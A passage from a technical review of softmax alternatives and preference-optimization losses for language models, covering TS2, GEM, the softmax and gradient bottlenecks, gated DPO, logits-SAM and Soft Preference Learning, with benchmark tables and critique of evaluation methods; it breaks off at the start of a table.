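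Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B using GEM with β at 0.7. The entropy of its outputs was 0.76, compared with 0.42 after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. Each model then attempted every programming problem in the HumanEval benchmark 100 times. The GEM model solved 82.5% of the problems at least once, and the cross-entropy model 75.5%. Without repeated attempts, the two models did equally well. The average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points with GEM and by 1.5 with cross-entropy, so GEM also preserved more of what the model had learned in pretraining.

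### The results

Xu and colleagues largely copied this setup. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with responses from other language models. They call the Qwen model Qwen-2.5-7B in their abstract but Qwen-2-7B in their tables and slides. They set the penalty weight to 0.25 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen.

For the chat test, AlpacaEval, each model wrote 32 responses to each of 805 prompts. A reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the win rate measures how well those responses did against GPT-4's. The three diversity scores measure distinct word sequences within a response, lack of word overlap between responses (Self-BLEU), and differences in meaning between responses (Sentence-BERT). The pass rates are the shares of HumanEval problems solved in one attempt or at least once in 100 attempts.

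| Model and measure | Cross-entropy | GEM | TS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, win rate | 29.77 | 31.53 | 33.12 |
| Llama, distinct sequences | 17.78 | 20.32 | 23.78 |
| Llama, 100 − Self-BLEU | 47.04 | 49.82 | 53.87 |
| Llama, Sentence-BERT | 9.97 | 11.16 | 12.80 |
| Llama, pass rate, 1 attempt | 24.6 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Llama, pass rate, 100 attempts | 72.6 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Qwen, win rate | 31.41 | 33.89 | 37.48 |
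| Qwen, pass rate, 1 attempt | 44.9 | 41.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen, pass rate, 100 attempts | 86.6 | 90.2 | 91.5 |

TS2 produced the most varied responses, poems and stories. The evidence that its responses are also better is weaker. Picking the best of 32 responses favours a model whose responses differ, because the best of a varied set tends to be better even if the average is no higher. With only two responses to choose from, TS2's win rate on Llama was 19.43%, slightly below cross-entropy's 19.88%. According to the paper's appendix, the win rate also comes from reward-model scores, so the same kind of score is used both to select the response and to judge it.

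The gain over GEM on Llama depends on the penalty weight too. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.25, TS2's win rate was 31.44%, just below GEM's. TS2 compares more favourably on MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations that doesn't involve selecting among samples. GPT-4.1 nano gave the TS2 model an average score of 6.65, compared with 6.24 for GEM and 5.99 for cross-entropy.

Xu and colleagues also report that TS2 preserves knowledge better, based on six general benchmarks where a model gets credit if any of its 32 answers is right. On Llama, TS2 averaged 88.88% and GEM 75.69%. But several of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, and WinoGrande has only two options per question, so 32 random guesses would almost always include the right one. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where guessing rarely works, the three methods were within a point of each other with 32 attempts, and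 TS2 was about four points behind with two. The detailed Qwen results are also unreliable, because from four attempts upward the figures for GSM8K and for the knowledge test MMLU are identical for every method.

### How much of the variety comes from the mismatch?

Training a model with one normalization and computing its probabilities with another changes its effective temperature. For example, a model that fits the 90% to 10% split perfectly with the sparsemax loss learns a logit gap of 0.8, because sparsemax probabilities differ by as much as the logits do. The softmax turns that gap into 69% to 31%. GEM also flattens the data distribution by design, since its best solution raises the true probabilities to the power β and rescales them. The table gives the likelier token's probability at temperature 1 and at 0.6, the temperature that Xu and colleagues used for chat and code.

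| Training loss | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| GEM (β = 0.7) | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Sparsemax, read with the softmax | 0.69 | 0.79 |

At temperature 0.6, the cross-entropy model is sharper than the data, so some of its lack of variety comes from the sampling settings. Xu and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to raise the cross-entropy model's temperature until its diversity matches that of TS2 and then compare quality. A higher temperature would also make unlikely tokens more probable, whereas the TS2 penalty keeps their probability low, so TS2 could still have better quality at the same diversity.

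### What the ablation separates

Xu and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. It comes closest to isolating the normalization, because one variant uses sparsemax in both training and generation. They tested the variants on AlpacaEval and describe the results as follows.

| Training loss | Generation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax with penalty (TS2) | Softmax | Best balance of win rate and diversity |
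| Sparsemax | Softmax | Very high diversity, win rate collapses |
| Sparsemax | Sparsemax | Competitive win rate, less diverse than TS2 |
| Cross-entropy with penalty | Softmax | Poor on both |

The collapse in the second row is the tail problem from the derivation. Across 100 prompts, tokens outside the sparsemax support held an average of 55.3% of the softmax probability after plain sparsemax training, and 6.9% with the penalty. When asked for a single-digit number, the model trained without the penalty spread its probability over many irrelevant tokens. Such noise raises diversity scores. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar case, in which one alternative to cross-entropy raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for distinct responses from 6.5 to 9.5 out of 10 while its usefulness score fell from 4.2 to 1.3.

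The third row shows that a fine-tuned chat model can work with sparsemax in both training and generation. Sparsemax may also concentrate probability less than the standard method. Xu and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each model's AlpacaEval responses. The average was about 0.90 after cross-entropy, 0.86 after GEM, and between 0.8 and 0.86 with sparsemax in both training and generation. TS2 had the lowest average. These probabilities come from different functions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is the opposite of what we would expect if exact zeros always made a model more concentrated.

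An appendix adds baselines that seem to contradict the third row. The win rate was 12.87% for "sparsemax" and 13.51% for 1.5-entmax, far below the 29.77% for cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues don't specify how these models generated text. They attribute the low win rates to neither loss suppressing the softmax tail, which suggests that the models used the softmax. Win rates this low are also consistent with the collapse in the second row. If so, they reflect the mismatch between training and generation and aren't evidence against entmax as an output.

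That reading conflicts with the result of Roulet and colleagues, who switched sparse-trained models to the softmax and saw almost no change. One possible explanation is that Llama's vocabulary is about four times as large as T5's, so the softmax can give more total probability to unlikely tokens. Another is that the sparsemax loss doesn't change the logits when the correct token already leads by at least 1, so a short fine-tuning run on a narrow task may preserve most of the large gaps between logits from pretraining. Neither explanation has been tested.

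Raising the penalty weight from 0.25 to 1 on Llama brought TS2's results close to those of ordinary cross-entropy training. The win rate fell from 33.12% to 30.39%, compared with 29.77% for cross-entropy, and the score for distinct sequences fell from 23.78 to 18.13, compared with 17.78. This is expected, because the penalty turns into cross-entropy once the correct token ranks first. At a weight of 5, both results fell below those of cross-entropy, to 25.34% and 13.44.

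In a smaller test on Llama-3.2-1B, Xu and colleagues replaced the sparsemax support in the penalty with a fixed number of top tokens. Cross-entropy scored 50. At a weight of 0.5, keeping the top three tokens scored 52.58 and the sparsemax support scored 51.03. At a weight of 0.25, the top three tokens scored 50.16 and the sparsemax support scored 53.73. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sparing a few likely alternatives, however the method selects them.

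On the model page *LLaMA-3.1-8B-TS2 (Training with Sparsemax+, Testing with Softmax)*, the uploader, xzybit, describes a weighting of tokens by entropy that doesn't appear in the paper's loss. To repeat the work, it would therefore be better to train from the published loss than to rely on the released weights.

### Calibration, refusals and later training

Xu and colleagues call the TS2 probabilities calibrated, but they don't compare confidence with accuracy or report an ECE. Their average token probabilities show that the model became less confident. If accuracy stays the same, lower confidence improves calibration only if the model was originally overconfident by more than half the drop. In the idealized 90% to 10% example, a model trained with sparsemax would be underconfident if its probabilities were computed with the softmax. None of their benchmarks measures refusals, so it is also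 unknown whether TS2 changes how often a model declines harmful or harmless requests.

The effect on later preference optimization is also unsettled. Squeezing is stronger when the starting distribution is more peaked, so DPO should cause less of it in a model that has a flatter distribution after SFT. However, Chen, Liu and Meng argue in *SED-SFT* that recent replacements for cross-entropy balance diversity and accuracy poorly and so lead to weaker results after reinforcement learning. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same base model with cross-entropy, GEM and TS2, run identical DPO on all three, and track where the probability removed from the rejected responses goes.

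## What does the softmax bottleneck contribute?

The calculations so far assume that every logit can change independently. In a language model, the logits come from a hidden state with a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, so the network can't set them all independently. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. It restricts the distributions that a model can express and the corrections that reach the network during training. Much of the limit comes from the linear layer before the softmax, so replacing the softmax removes only part of it.

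### The rank argument

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, arrange the logits in a table with one row per context and one column per token. With *N* contexts, *V* tokens and a hidden state of *d* numbers, the table is the product of two thin matrices:

$$Z = H W^\top$$

*H* holds one hidden state per context, and *W* is the unembedding matrix. Both have *d* columns. Each row of *Z* is therefore a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *W*, and the weights are the entries of that context's hidden state. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, so the rank of *Z* is at most *d*.

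To get log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts the logarithm of its denominator from every entry in a row. This adds a multiple of a row of ones to each row, which raises the rank by at most one, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most *d* + 1. If the true table for a language has a higher rank, no model with hidden size *d* can match it in every context, however large the rest of the network is.

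For example, a model whose hidden state is a single number *h* can't produce this table:

| Context | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The logarithms of these probabilities form a table of rank 3, but the limit for *d* = 1 is 2. With *d* = 1, each token's unembedding is a single number, and its logit is that number times *h*. A positive *h* makes the token with the largest number most likely, and a negative *h* makes the token with the smallest number most likely, so the token in between can never be the single most likely one. Two dimensions are enough. If the three unembeddings are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, a hidden state of length about 1.39 pointing toward the right token's unembedding gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

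Yang and colleagues gave reasons to expect that real language exceeds the limit, though they could not prove it. "North" often precedes "Korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They expected this dependence on context to produce a high rank. A low rank would also mean that every meaning can be made by combining a few hundred basic patterns, and they knew of no linguistic concept that matches these patterns.

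### The cures and what became of them

Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes. The network computes several hidden states for each context, turns each into a distribution with its own softmax, and takes a weighted average of the distributions. The logarithm of this average is not linear in the logits, so the rank limit no longer applies. On Penn Treebank, a news corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the softmax model's log-probabilities had rank 400, equal to its hidden size. A mixture of 15 softmaxes with a hidden size of 280 reached rank 9,981.

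The mixture also improved predictions, lowering test perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 on Penn Treebank and from 42.8 to 37.1 on the much larger 1B Word dataset. As a control, Yang and colleagues averaged the hidden states before a single softmax, which keeps the rank low. This did worse than the mixture on all three datasets where they tried it. The mixture usually made training two to three times slower.

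Sigsoftmax, which multiplies the exponential by a logistic function, raises the rank without extra parameters. Kanai and colleagues report lower perplexity than with the softmax on both of their datasets. But their results on Penn Treebank don't show that a higher rank brings better predictions:

| Output function | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with the exponential replaced by a logistic function | 1,304 | 48.9 |
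| Sigsoftmax | 4,640 | 49.2 |
| Softmax with the exponential replaced by a rectifier | 8,243 | about 278,000 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,980 | 48.0 |

The rectifier failed because its training was numerically unstable. In *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021) built a large family of sigsoftmax variants with different ranks. They found only a weak correlation between rank and perplexity, and concluded that a high rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for better predictions.

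The three-token example shows that extra rank doesn't always let every token come first. Kanai and colleagues use a one-number hidden state and unembeddings of 1, 2 and 0 to prove that sigsoftmax can exceed softmax's rank limit. Its log-probabilities reach rank 3, but sigsoftmax keeps the order of the logits, so the token with unembedding 1 never comes first. A mixture of softmaxes can't put that token first either. Each component's probability is a convex function of the unembedding, and so is their average, so the highest probability always goes to a token with unembedding 0 or 2.

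Output layers designed to relieve the softmax bottleneck have brought small gains on Transformers. In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, Chang and McCallum (2022) replaced the output layer of pretrained GPT-2 models and continued training. For the small model, a mixture of three softmaxes lowered perplexity on web text from 18.72 to 18.63 but raised the time per batch from 84 to 130 milliseconds. Sigsoftmax matched that perplexity gain in the small model but raised the medium model's perplexity from 15.89 to 16.07.

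There is also evidence against the high-rank hypothesis. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) counted which tokens followed about 84,000 strings in the Pythia models' training data. Izzo then fitted a rank-2,560 table of logits to the resulting distributions without using a network. The table fitted them far better than even the largest trained Pythia model did, so the rank limit does not explain the models' poorer fit on this sample. However, 84,000 contexts are few compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank structure persists in larger samples.

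### What two dimensions can express

Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough, in theory, to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context. They place all the token unembeddings at different points on a circle and point the hidden state at the desired token. When the hidden state has length zero, every token has probability 1/*V*. As it gets longer, the desired token's probability approaches 1, so some length in between gives exactly the right probability.

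The proof shows that a construction exists, but not that training would find it. With 50,000 tokens evenly spaced around the circle, neighbouring tokens have nearly identical unembeddings, so a top probability of 0.9 would need a hidden state about 370 million times as long as an unembedding. The construction also gives no control over the next most likely tokens, which are always the top token's neighbours on the circle.

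Basri and Jacobs (2026) extend the result to the top *m* tokens in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*. Their bounds show that even a random unembedding matrix allows accurate probabilities for fairly large *m*, and experiments on random and trained matrices support this. Sampling rules such as top-p discard the least likely tokens, so the rank limit may have little effect on most generated text.

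### Distributions with several peaks

Trained unembeddings aren't random, and their structure can rule out particular distributions. Chang and McCallum use a sentence about a jester who has to choose between a woman and a king when deciding whom to bow to first. The sentence breaks off just before it names the choice, so the next word should be "woman" or "king". But word vectors tend to form parallelograms, in which king + woman equals queen + man. Every logit is the product of the hidden state with an unembedding, so the logits obey the same equation in every context. Under the softmax, this becomes

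$$p_{\text{king}}\; p_{\text{woman}} = p_{\text{queen}}\; p_{\text{man}}$$

If "king" should have a probability of 0.5 and "woman" 0.4, their product is 0.2. "Queen" and "man" share at most 0.1, so their product can't exceed 0.0025, but softmax requires the two products to be equal when the four words form an exact parallelogram. A larger hidden state doesn't help as long as the parallelogram stays exact. Another order-preserving normalization doesn't help either, because "queen" and "man" can't both have lower logits than "king" and "woman" when the two pairs have the same sum.

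In trained models the equation holds only approximately, so a long enough hidden state could separate the words. To see whether fine-tuning achieves this, Chang and McCallum trained GPT-2 Small on 122,000 sentences that end in one of two words mentioned earlier. They froze the unembeddings, since the model would otherwise have memorized the training pairs, and tested it on sentences with new word pairs. The table gives the perplexity of the final word on validation sentences.

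| Output layer | Words on the diagonal (king, woman) | Words on an edge (king, queen) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.30 | 2.11 |
| Mixture of three softmaxes | 1.75 | 1.87 |

The mixture helped most where the geometry limits the softmax. In a sentence about preferring either Paris or Germany, the softmax model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.893, "France" 0.045 and "Germany" 0.033. Chang and McCallum's multi-facet softmax, an extended mixture, gave "Paris" 0.544 and "Germany" 0.389.

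The fine-tuning was supervised, but the result resembles mass concentration, in which one valid answer takes most of the probability. Pretrained models have the same rank limit from the softmax bottleneck, so the limit can at most affect which other answers keep appreciable probability when alignment training sharpens the distribution.

### The gradient bottleneck

The linear layer also limits what the network learns from its errors. Training computes a gradient *g* with one entry per logit, and backpropagation passes it to the hidden state as *W*ᵀ*g*, which has only *d* entries. The part of *g* that *W*ᵀ maps to zero never reaches the layers below. Godey and Artzi found that this part accounts for 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm, or length, in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models.

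When the lost part of the gradient has 95% to 99% of the original length, the surviving part has between 14% and 31% of it, not 1% to 5%. This is because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The range agrees with the paper's other measurement, a cosine similarity of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 between the full gradient and the surviving part.

The three-token model with unembeddings 1, 2 and 0 shows how this happens. With *h* = 1, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. If token 1 is correct, the gradient is (−0.755, 0.665, 0.090), and the hidden state receives 1 × (−0.755) + 2 × 0.665 = 0.575. Changes in *h* can act on only part of the gradient. That part has 25% of the gradient's length, and the lost part has 97%.

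To test whether the loss matters, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same Transformer layers with a hidden size of 4,096, but the output matrix was a product of two smaller matrices, which limited its rank to values from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, sixteen times faster. The weighted average benchmark score was 41.4 at rank 32, 47.2 at 256, 48.5 at 1,024 and 49.4 at 4,096. Most of the damage therefore occurs at ranks far below those of current models, though scores still rose slightly between ranks 1,024 and 4,096.

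Godey and Artzi also built an artificial language, SpamLang, in which each sequence repeats a single random symbol. A model only has to copy the previous symbol, and their two-dimensional proof shows that the output layer can express the solution. With a hidden size of 576, training succeeded at small vocabularies but became steadily harder as the vocabulary grew. At 131,072 symbols, none of the learning rates they tried worked properly. They attribute the failure to the compressed gradient.

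Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the measurements but disputes that the compression is harmful. The part of the gradient that does not reach the hidden state still updates the unembedding matrix. In the three-token example, a step of size 1 on the unembeddings changes the logits to 1.755, 1.335 and −0.090, which puts token 1 first with a probability of 0.551. No change to the hidden state could have done that. When Murugan removed this part of the gradient from the matrix update in a small model, validation loss rose by 0.63, more than in any other test on that model.

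Lowering the rank of the output matrix also limits what the model can express, so the 2-billion-parameter comparison mixes that effect with the effect of a lower-rank gradient. Murugan separated the two by reducing the rank of the gradient sent back without changing the forward computation. At half rank, this raised the loss by 0.059, while a half-rank output matrix raised it by 0.180. Much of the harm from a low-rank output matrix therefore seems to come from the forward computation, at least in Murugan's models, which had at most 2.26 million parameters.

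Another problem with SpamLang is that each sequence has 64 positions but only one randomly drawn symbol. So at the largest vocabulary, the model saw about five independent sequences per symbol, not the roughly 300 examples that Godey and Artzi count. Murugan trained a simple model on a related task with the same total number of positions. It reached 100% accuracy with sequences of length 1 and 26.6% with length 64. Too few independent examples could therefore explain the original failure.

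The compression is well established, but it is less clear how much it harms large models. Godey and Artzi tried three ways to reduce the compression, and all three slowed training. None of Murugan's extra feedback routes reliably beat ordinary backpropagation. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second pathway for predictions and gradients to ease the bottlenecks in both.

### Why another normalization leaves the loss in place

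A different normalization changes the gradient *g*, but *g* is still multiplied by *W*ᵀ. Godey and Artzi argue more generally that any function applied to the hidden state has a Jacobian of rank at most *d*, because it has only *d* inputs. This limit also applies to sigsoftmax and the mixture of softmaxes, although both raise the rank of the predictions.

Making the gradient sparse doesn't avoid the loss either. If the unembeddings pointed in random directions, the surviving part of any gradient would have about √(*d*/*V*) of its length, whether the gradient had three nonzero entries or 100,000. For a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the surviving part would have 18% of the gradient's length, and the lost part, which is perpendicular to it, would have 98%. The measured losses are therefore about what we would expect from the dimensions alone. A function could still preserve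 more of the useful directions, but Godey and Artzi leave the search for one to future work.

### Two kinds of coupling in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning one token affects others in two ways. The normalization couples their probabilities, because they must sum to one. The low-rank layer couples their logits before any normalization applies. For a small step of size η on the hidden state, both appear in one calculation:

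$$\Delta z = -\eta\, W W^\top g, \qquad \Delta p \approx J\, \Delta z$$

*J* is the Jacobian of the normalization. The single-step calculations in earlier sections in effect replace *WW*ᵀ with the identity matrix, which lets each logit move independently. Each entry of *WW*ᵀ is the dot product of two tokens' unembeddings, so the logits of tokens with similar unembeddings move together. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution* (2023) notes that similar words have similar unembeddings after pretraining, and that a word's unembedding is the same in every context.

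At the first token where a preferred and a rejected response differ, the terms that depend on the normalization cancel in DPO and in its Fenchel-Young version. Apart from an overall weight, the change in any logit is then

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\; w_i \cdot (w_{\text{preferred}} - w_{\text{rejected}})$$

A token gains if its unembedding resembles the preferred token's more than the rejected one's, even if it appears in neither response. Suppose the preferred token has the unembedding (1, 0), the rejected one (0.8, 0.6) and a third token (0.6, −0.8). Each unit of step size raises the preferred logit by 0.2, lowers the rejected one by 0.2 and raises the third by 0.6. Starting from a hidden state of (2, 0), a step of size 2 has these effects:

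| Normalization | Preferred | Rejected | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.472 → 0.435 | 0.316 → 0.131 | 0.212 → 0.435 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.568 → 0.495 | 0.307 → 0.011 | 0.125 → 0.495 |
| Sparsemax | 0.700 → 0.500 | 0.300 → 0 | 0 → 0.500 |

This step lowers the preferred token's probability under all three functions, although a very small step would raise it slightly. The drop is largest under sparsemax, where the third token's probability rises from zero to one half. Razin and colleagues traced likelihood displacement to this kind of similarity between unembeddings, and changing the normalization would not remove that similarity.

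The example updates only the hidden state. Updates to the unembedding matrix would directly raise the preferred logit and lower the rejected one, which would work against the drop. If fine-tuning freezes that matrix, this correction is missing, and Murugan's point that the lost part of the gradient still trains the output layer would not apply.

The experiments on the gradient bottleneck all used ordinary next-token training, so its role in preference optimization is an inference. The loss of gradient norm may matter less there, because at the first token where the preferred and rejected responses differ, the hidden state still receives exactly the direction that widens the gap between the two tokens' logits. But the output layer has low rank, so the same update also moves other logits. With random unembeddings and a hidden size of 4,096, a typical unrelated logit would move only about 2%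 as far as the preferred token's. Harmful side effects should therefore involve tokens whose unembeddings are closely related to those of the preferred or rejected token, especially tokens that are already likely.

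## Can the side effects be reduced while the softmax stays?

Most attempts to reduce the side effects of preference optimization change the loss or the KL penalty and keep the softmax. If such a change removes a side effect, the softmax alone didn't cause it, though it may still have contributed. Squeezing, for example, requires both a normalization that moves freed probability to likely tokens and a loss that keeps penalizing unlikely ones, so removing either should stop it.

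### Weakening the penalty on unlikely responses

DPO goes on penalizing a rejected response after it has become very unlikely, which is when squeezing is strongest. *Gradient-Gated DPO* scales down the rejected term with a gate *g*, a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_w - g\,d_l\,]\big)$$

Here *d_w* and *d_l* are the preferred and rejected log-ratios from the DPO loss. The gate *g* depends on the rejected response's current probability. In one version, *g* = σ(50(*s* − 0.1)), where *s* is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. At *s* = 0.3 the gate is almost 1, so training proceeds as in DPO. At 0.1 it halves the rejected term, and at 0.01 it leaves about 1% of it. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead, and its gate never falls below 0.44.

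The gate also helps the preferred response directly. When the rejected response's probability collapses, the margin widens quickly, which weakens DPO's updates to both responses. Gating slows this widening, so the updates keep strongly raising the preferred response's probability for longer. In Pythia-410M, the average update weight fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 examples under DPO, but by only about 25% with either gate.

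The paper compares the gate with three other losses. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed target margin. Cal-DPO adds terms that pull each log-ratio toward its own fixed target. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a scheduled coefficient that is the same for every pair. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model for Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic-HH.

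| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate, geometric mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate, tenth percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

A fall of 11.90 log units makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. Both gates turn that fall into a small gain, and so does Cal-DPO without a gate. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which is to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, didn't help here. The preferred responses still lost 12.20 log units.

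The gated models also separate preferred from rejected responses by a smaller margin. If the drops scaled with the margin, DPO at a margin of 8.48 would lower preferred responses by about 7.0 and unrelated ones by about 16.2. On that rough assumption, the smaller margin explains a little under half of the improvement for unrelated responses. IPO is a better comparison because it reached exactly the same margin as the first gate. Its unrelated responses still fell over five times as much, so the side effects depend on how a training loss produces the margin as well as on the margin's size.

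Squeezing also varied between models. Under DPO on Anthropic-HH, preferred responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B's rejected responses also fell by only 0.88, which means that training had hardly changed the model. The difference between the two models is therefore weak evidence that the softmax matters little, even though both use one. With the gate, preferred responses rose in all four models on both datasets.

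Evidence that the gated models write better answers is weak. Two language models compared answers from the gated models and their ungated counterparts on 30 prompts, and picked the gated model's answer in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons. With so few prompts, a result near 52% could easily be chance. The paper leaves standard benchmarks and the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work.

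### Correcting the step at the output layer

Luo and colleagues, who explain squeezing through the curvature of the loss, keep the DPO loss but train with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM shifts the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Their variant, logits-SAM, shifts only the output layer's weights. This adds 2–3% to the training time, whereas ordinary SAM nearly doubles it.

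For a penalty on one token, the method in effect subtracts a multiple of the probability change that the step would otherwise cause. In the four-token example, penalizing token 4 changes the logits by 0.532, 0.323, 0.119 and −0.974. Subtracting twice the probability change makes these 0.365, 0.357, 0.180 and −0.902. Token 1's probability then rises from 0.532 to 0.555 instead of 0.606, and token 2's rises to 0.334 instead of falling to 0.298. The factor of two is only for illustration. Luo and colleagues' best ρ was 0.0001, which can change a logit by at most 0.0001 times the length of the hidden state, so the correction is probably much weaker in practice.

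Even so, the probabilities moved as predicted. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the probability of preferred responses, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability. With logits-SAM, Pythia-2.8B's win rate against human-preferred answers rose from 56.35% to 60.51% on Anthropic-HH and from 34.78% to 36.57% on a summarization task. Mistral-7B's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 19.0% to 23.1%.

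The gains depend on ρ. When ρ was a tenth of its best value, two of the four reported win rates on Pythia-2.8B fell below those of ordinary DPO, and all four did when ρ was a hundred times its best value. Luo and colleagues tried three values for each setting, so some of the improvement may come from picking the best one.

### The ideal policy is already a softmax

Changing the gradient doesn't change what the training objective rewards. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts:

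$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

*H* is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over whole responses. Adding the reward turns the RLHF objective into

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \beta H(\pi)$$

This is the same optimization problem that produces the softmax over tokens, with responses in place of tokens. Rafailov and colleagues' exponential solution is therefore a softmax over responses, with log π_ref + *r*/β as the logits.

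With a small β, even a small reward gap leads to near certainty. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.2, which is roughly the gap a reward model learns if 55% of people prefer one of them. At β = 0.1, the higher-reward response gets 88% of the probability. At β = 0.01, it becomes *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as the other.

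Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. They prove that the ideal policy raises each response's share of people's preferences to the power 1/β, so an 80% majority becomes 99.9999% at β = 0.1. In one of their examples, 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people choose the four answers to a survey question. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 gives the most popular one a probability of 99.996%.

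*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every response keeps a probability above zero. This is strictly true, but a response with a probability of 0.0001% would appear only about once in a million samples. Having no penalty would be worse still, because, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out, maximizing reward alone puts all the probability on the single best response.

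### Separating entropy from the pull toward the reference

In the KL penalty, β weights both the entropy and the pull toward the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, written here as γ, and call the method Soft Preference Learning. The ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\gamma}\; e^{r(y)/\gamma}$$

With γ = 1 and a reference model that gives the responses equal probability, a response preferred by an 80% majority gets 80% of the probability. The matching DPO loss multiplies the current model's log-probabilities by γ and the reference model's by β, so the method needs neither a reward model nor a new output layer.

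The formula also shows a drawback. At γ = 1 and β = 0.1, it raises the reference probabilities only to the power 0.1, so a garbled response that was a billion times less likely than a good one under the reference model would be only about eight times less likely before accounting for rewards. DPO with β = 1 would keep the billion-to-one ratio and also give the majority 80%, but it would hold the model much closer to the reference everywhere else. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values of γ worked best.

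The ratio γ/β works like a temperature for whole responses. Unlike a temperature applied token by token, it never changes which of two responses is more likely. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at a raised temperature, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and in six when they also allowed sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens.

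Variety helped most on hard problems. On the hardest GSM8K questions, Soft Preference Learning with 128 attempts solved 10% more than ordinary DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. On easy and medium questions, ordinary DPO did best.

Calibration also improved. On the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO had a higher ECE than the SFT model it started from. Raising γ/β brought the ECE below that of the SFT model and kept accuracy about the same as with DPO. But the test used only the probabilities of the letters A to D. When the answer is one token, a temperature for whole responses does the same thing as a temperature for tokens, so rescaling the DPO model's logits might have worked just as well.

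### Replacing the exponential in the penalty

Other penalties change the exponential itself. *Beyond Reverse KL* derives the ideal policy for *f*-divergences, the penalties built from a function *f* of the probability ratio:

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-c}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant *c* makes the probabilities sum to one. The usual penalty, reverse KL, has a logarithm as *f*′, so the inverse of *f*′ is the exponential. Forward KL swaps the two distributions, which makes the inverse a reciprocal. For the chi-squared divergence, the inverse is a straight line cut off at zero, the same shape as sparsemax.

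A Tsallis entropy can also replace Shannon's entropy in the split objective, which makes the ideal policy an entmax over whole responses.

The table applies these formulas, with β = 0.1, to two responses that are equally likely under the reference model. It gives the probability of the better response when 55% or 80% of people prefer it.

| Penalty | 55% prefer it | 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
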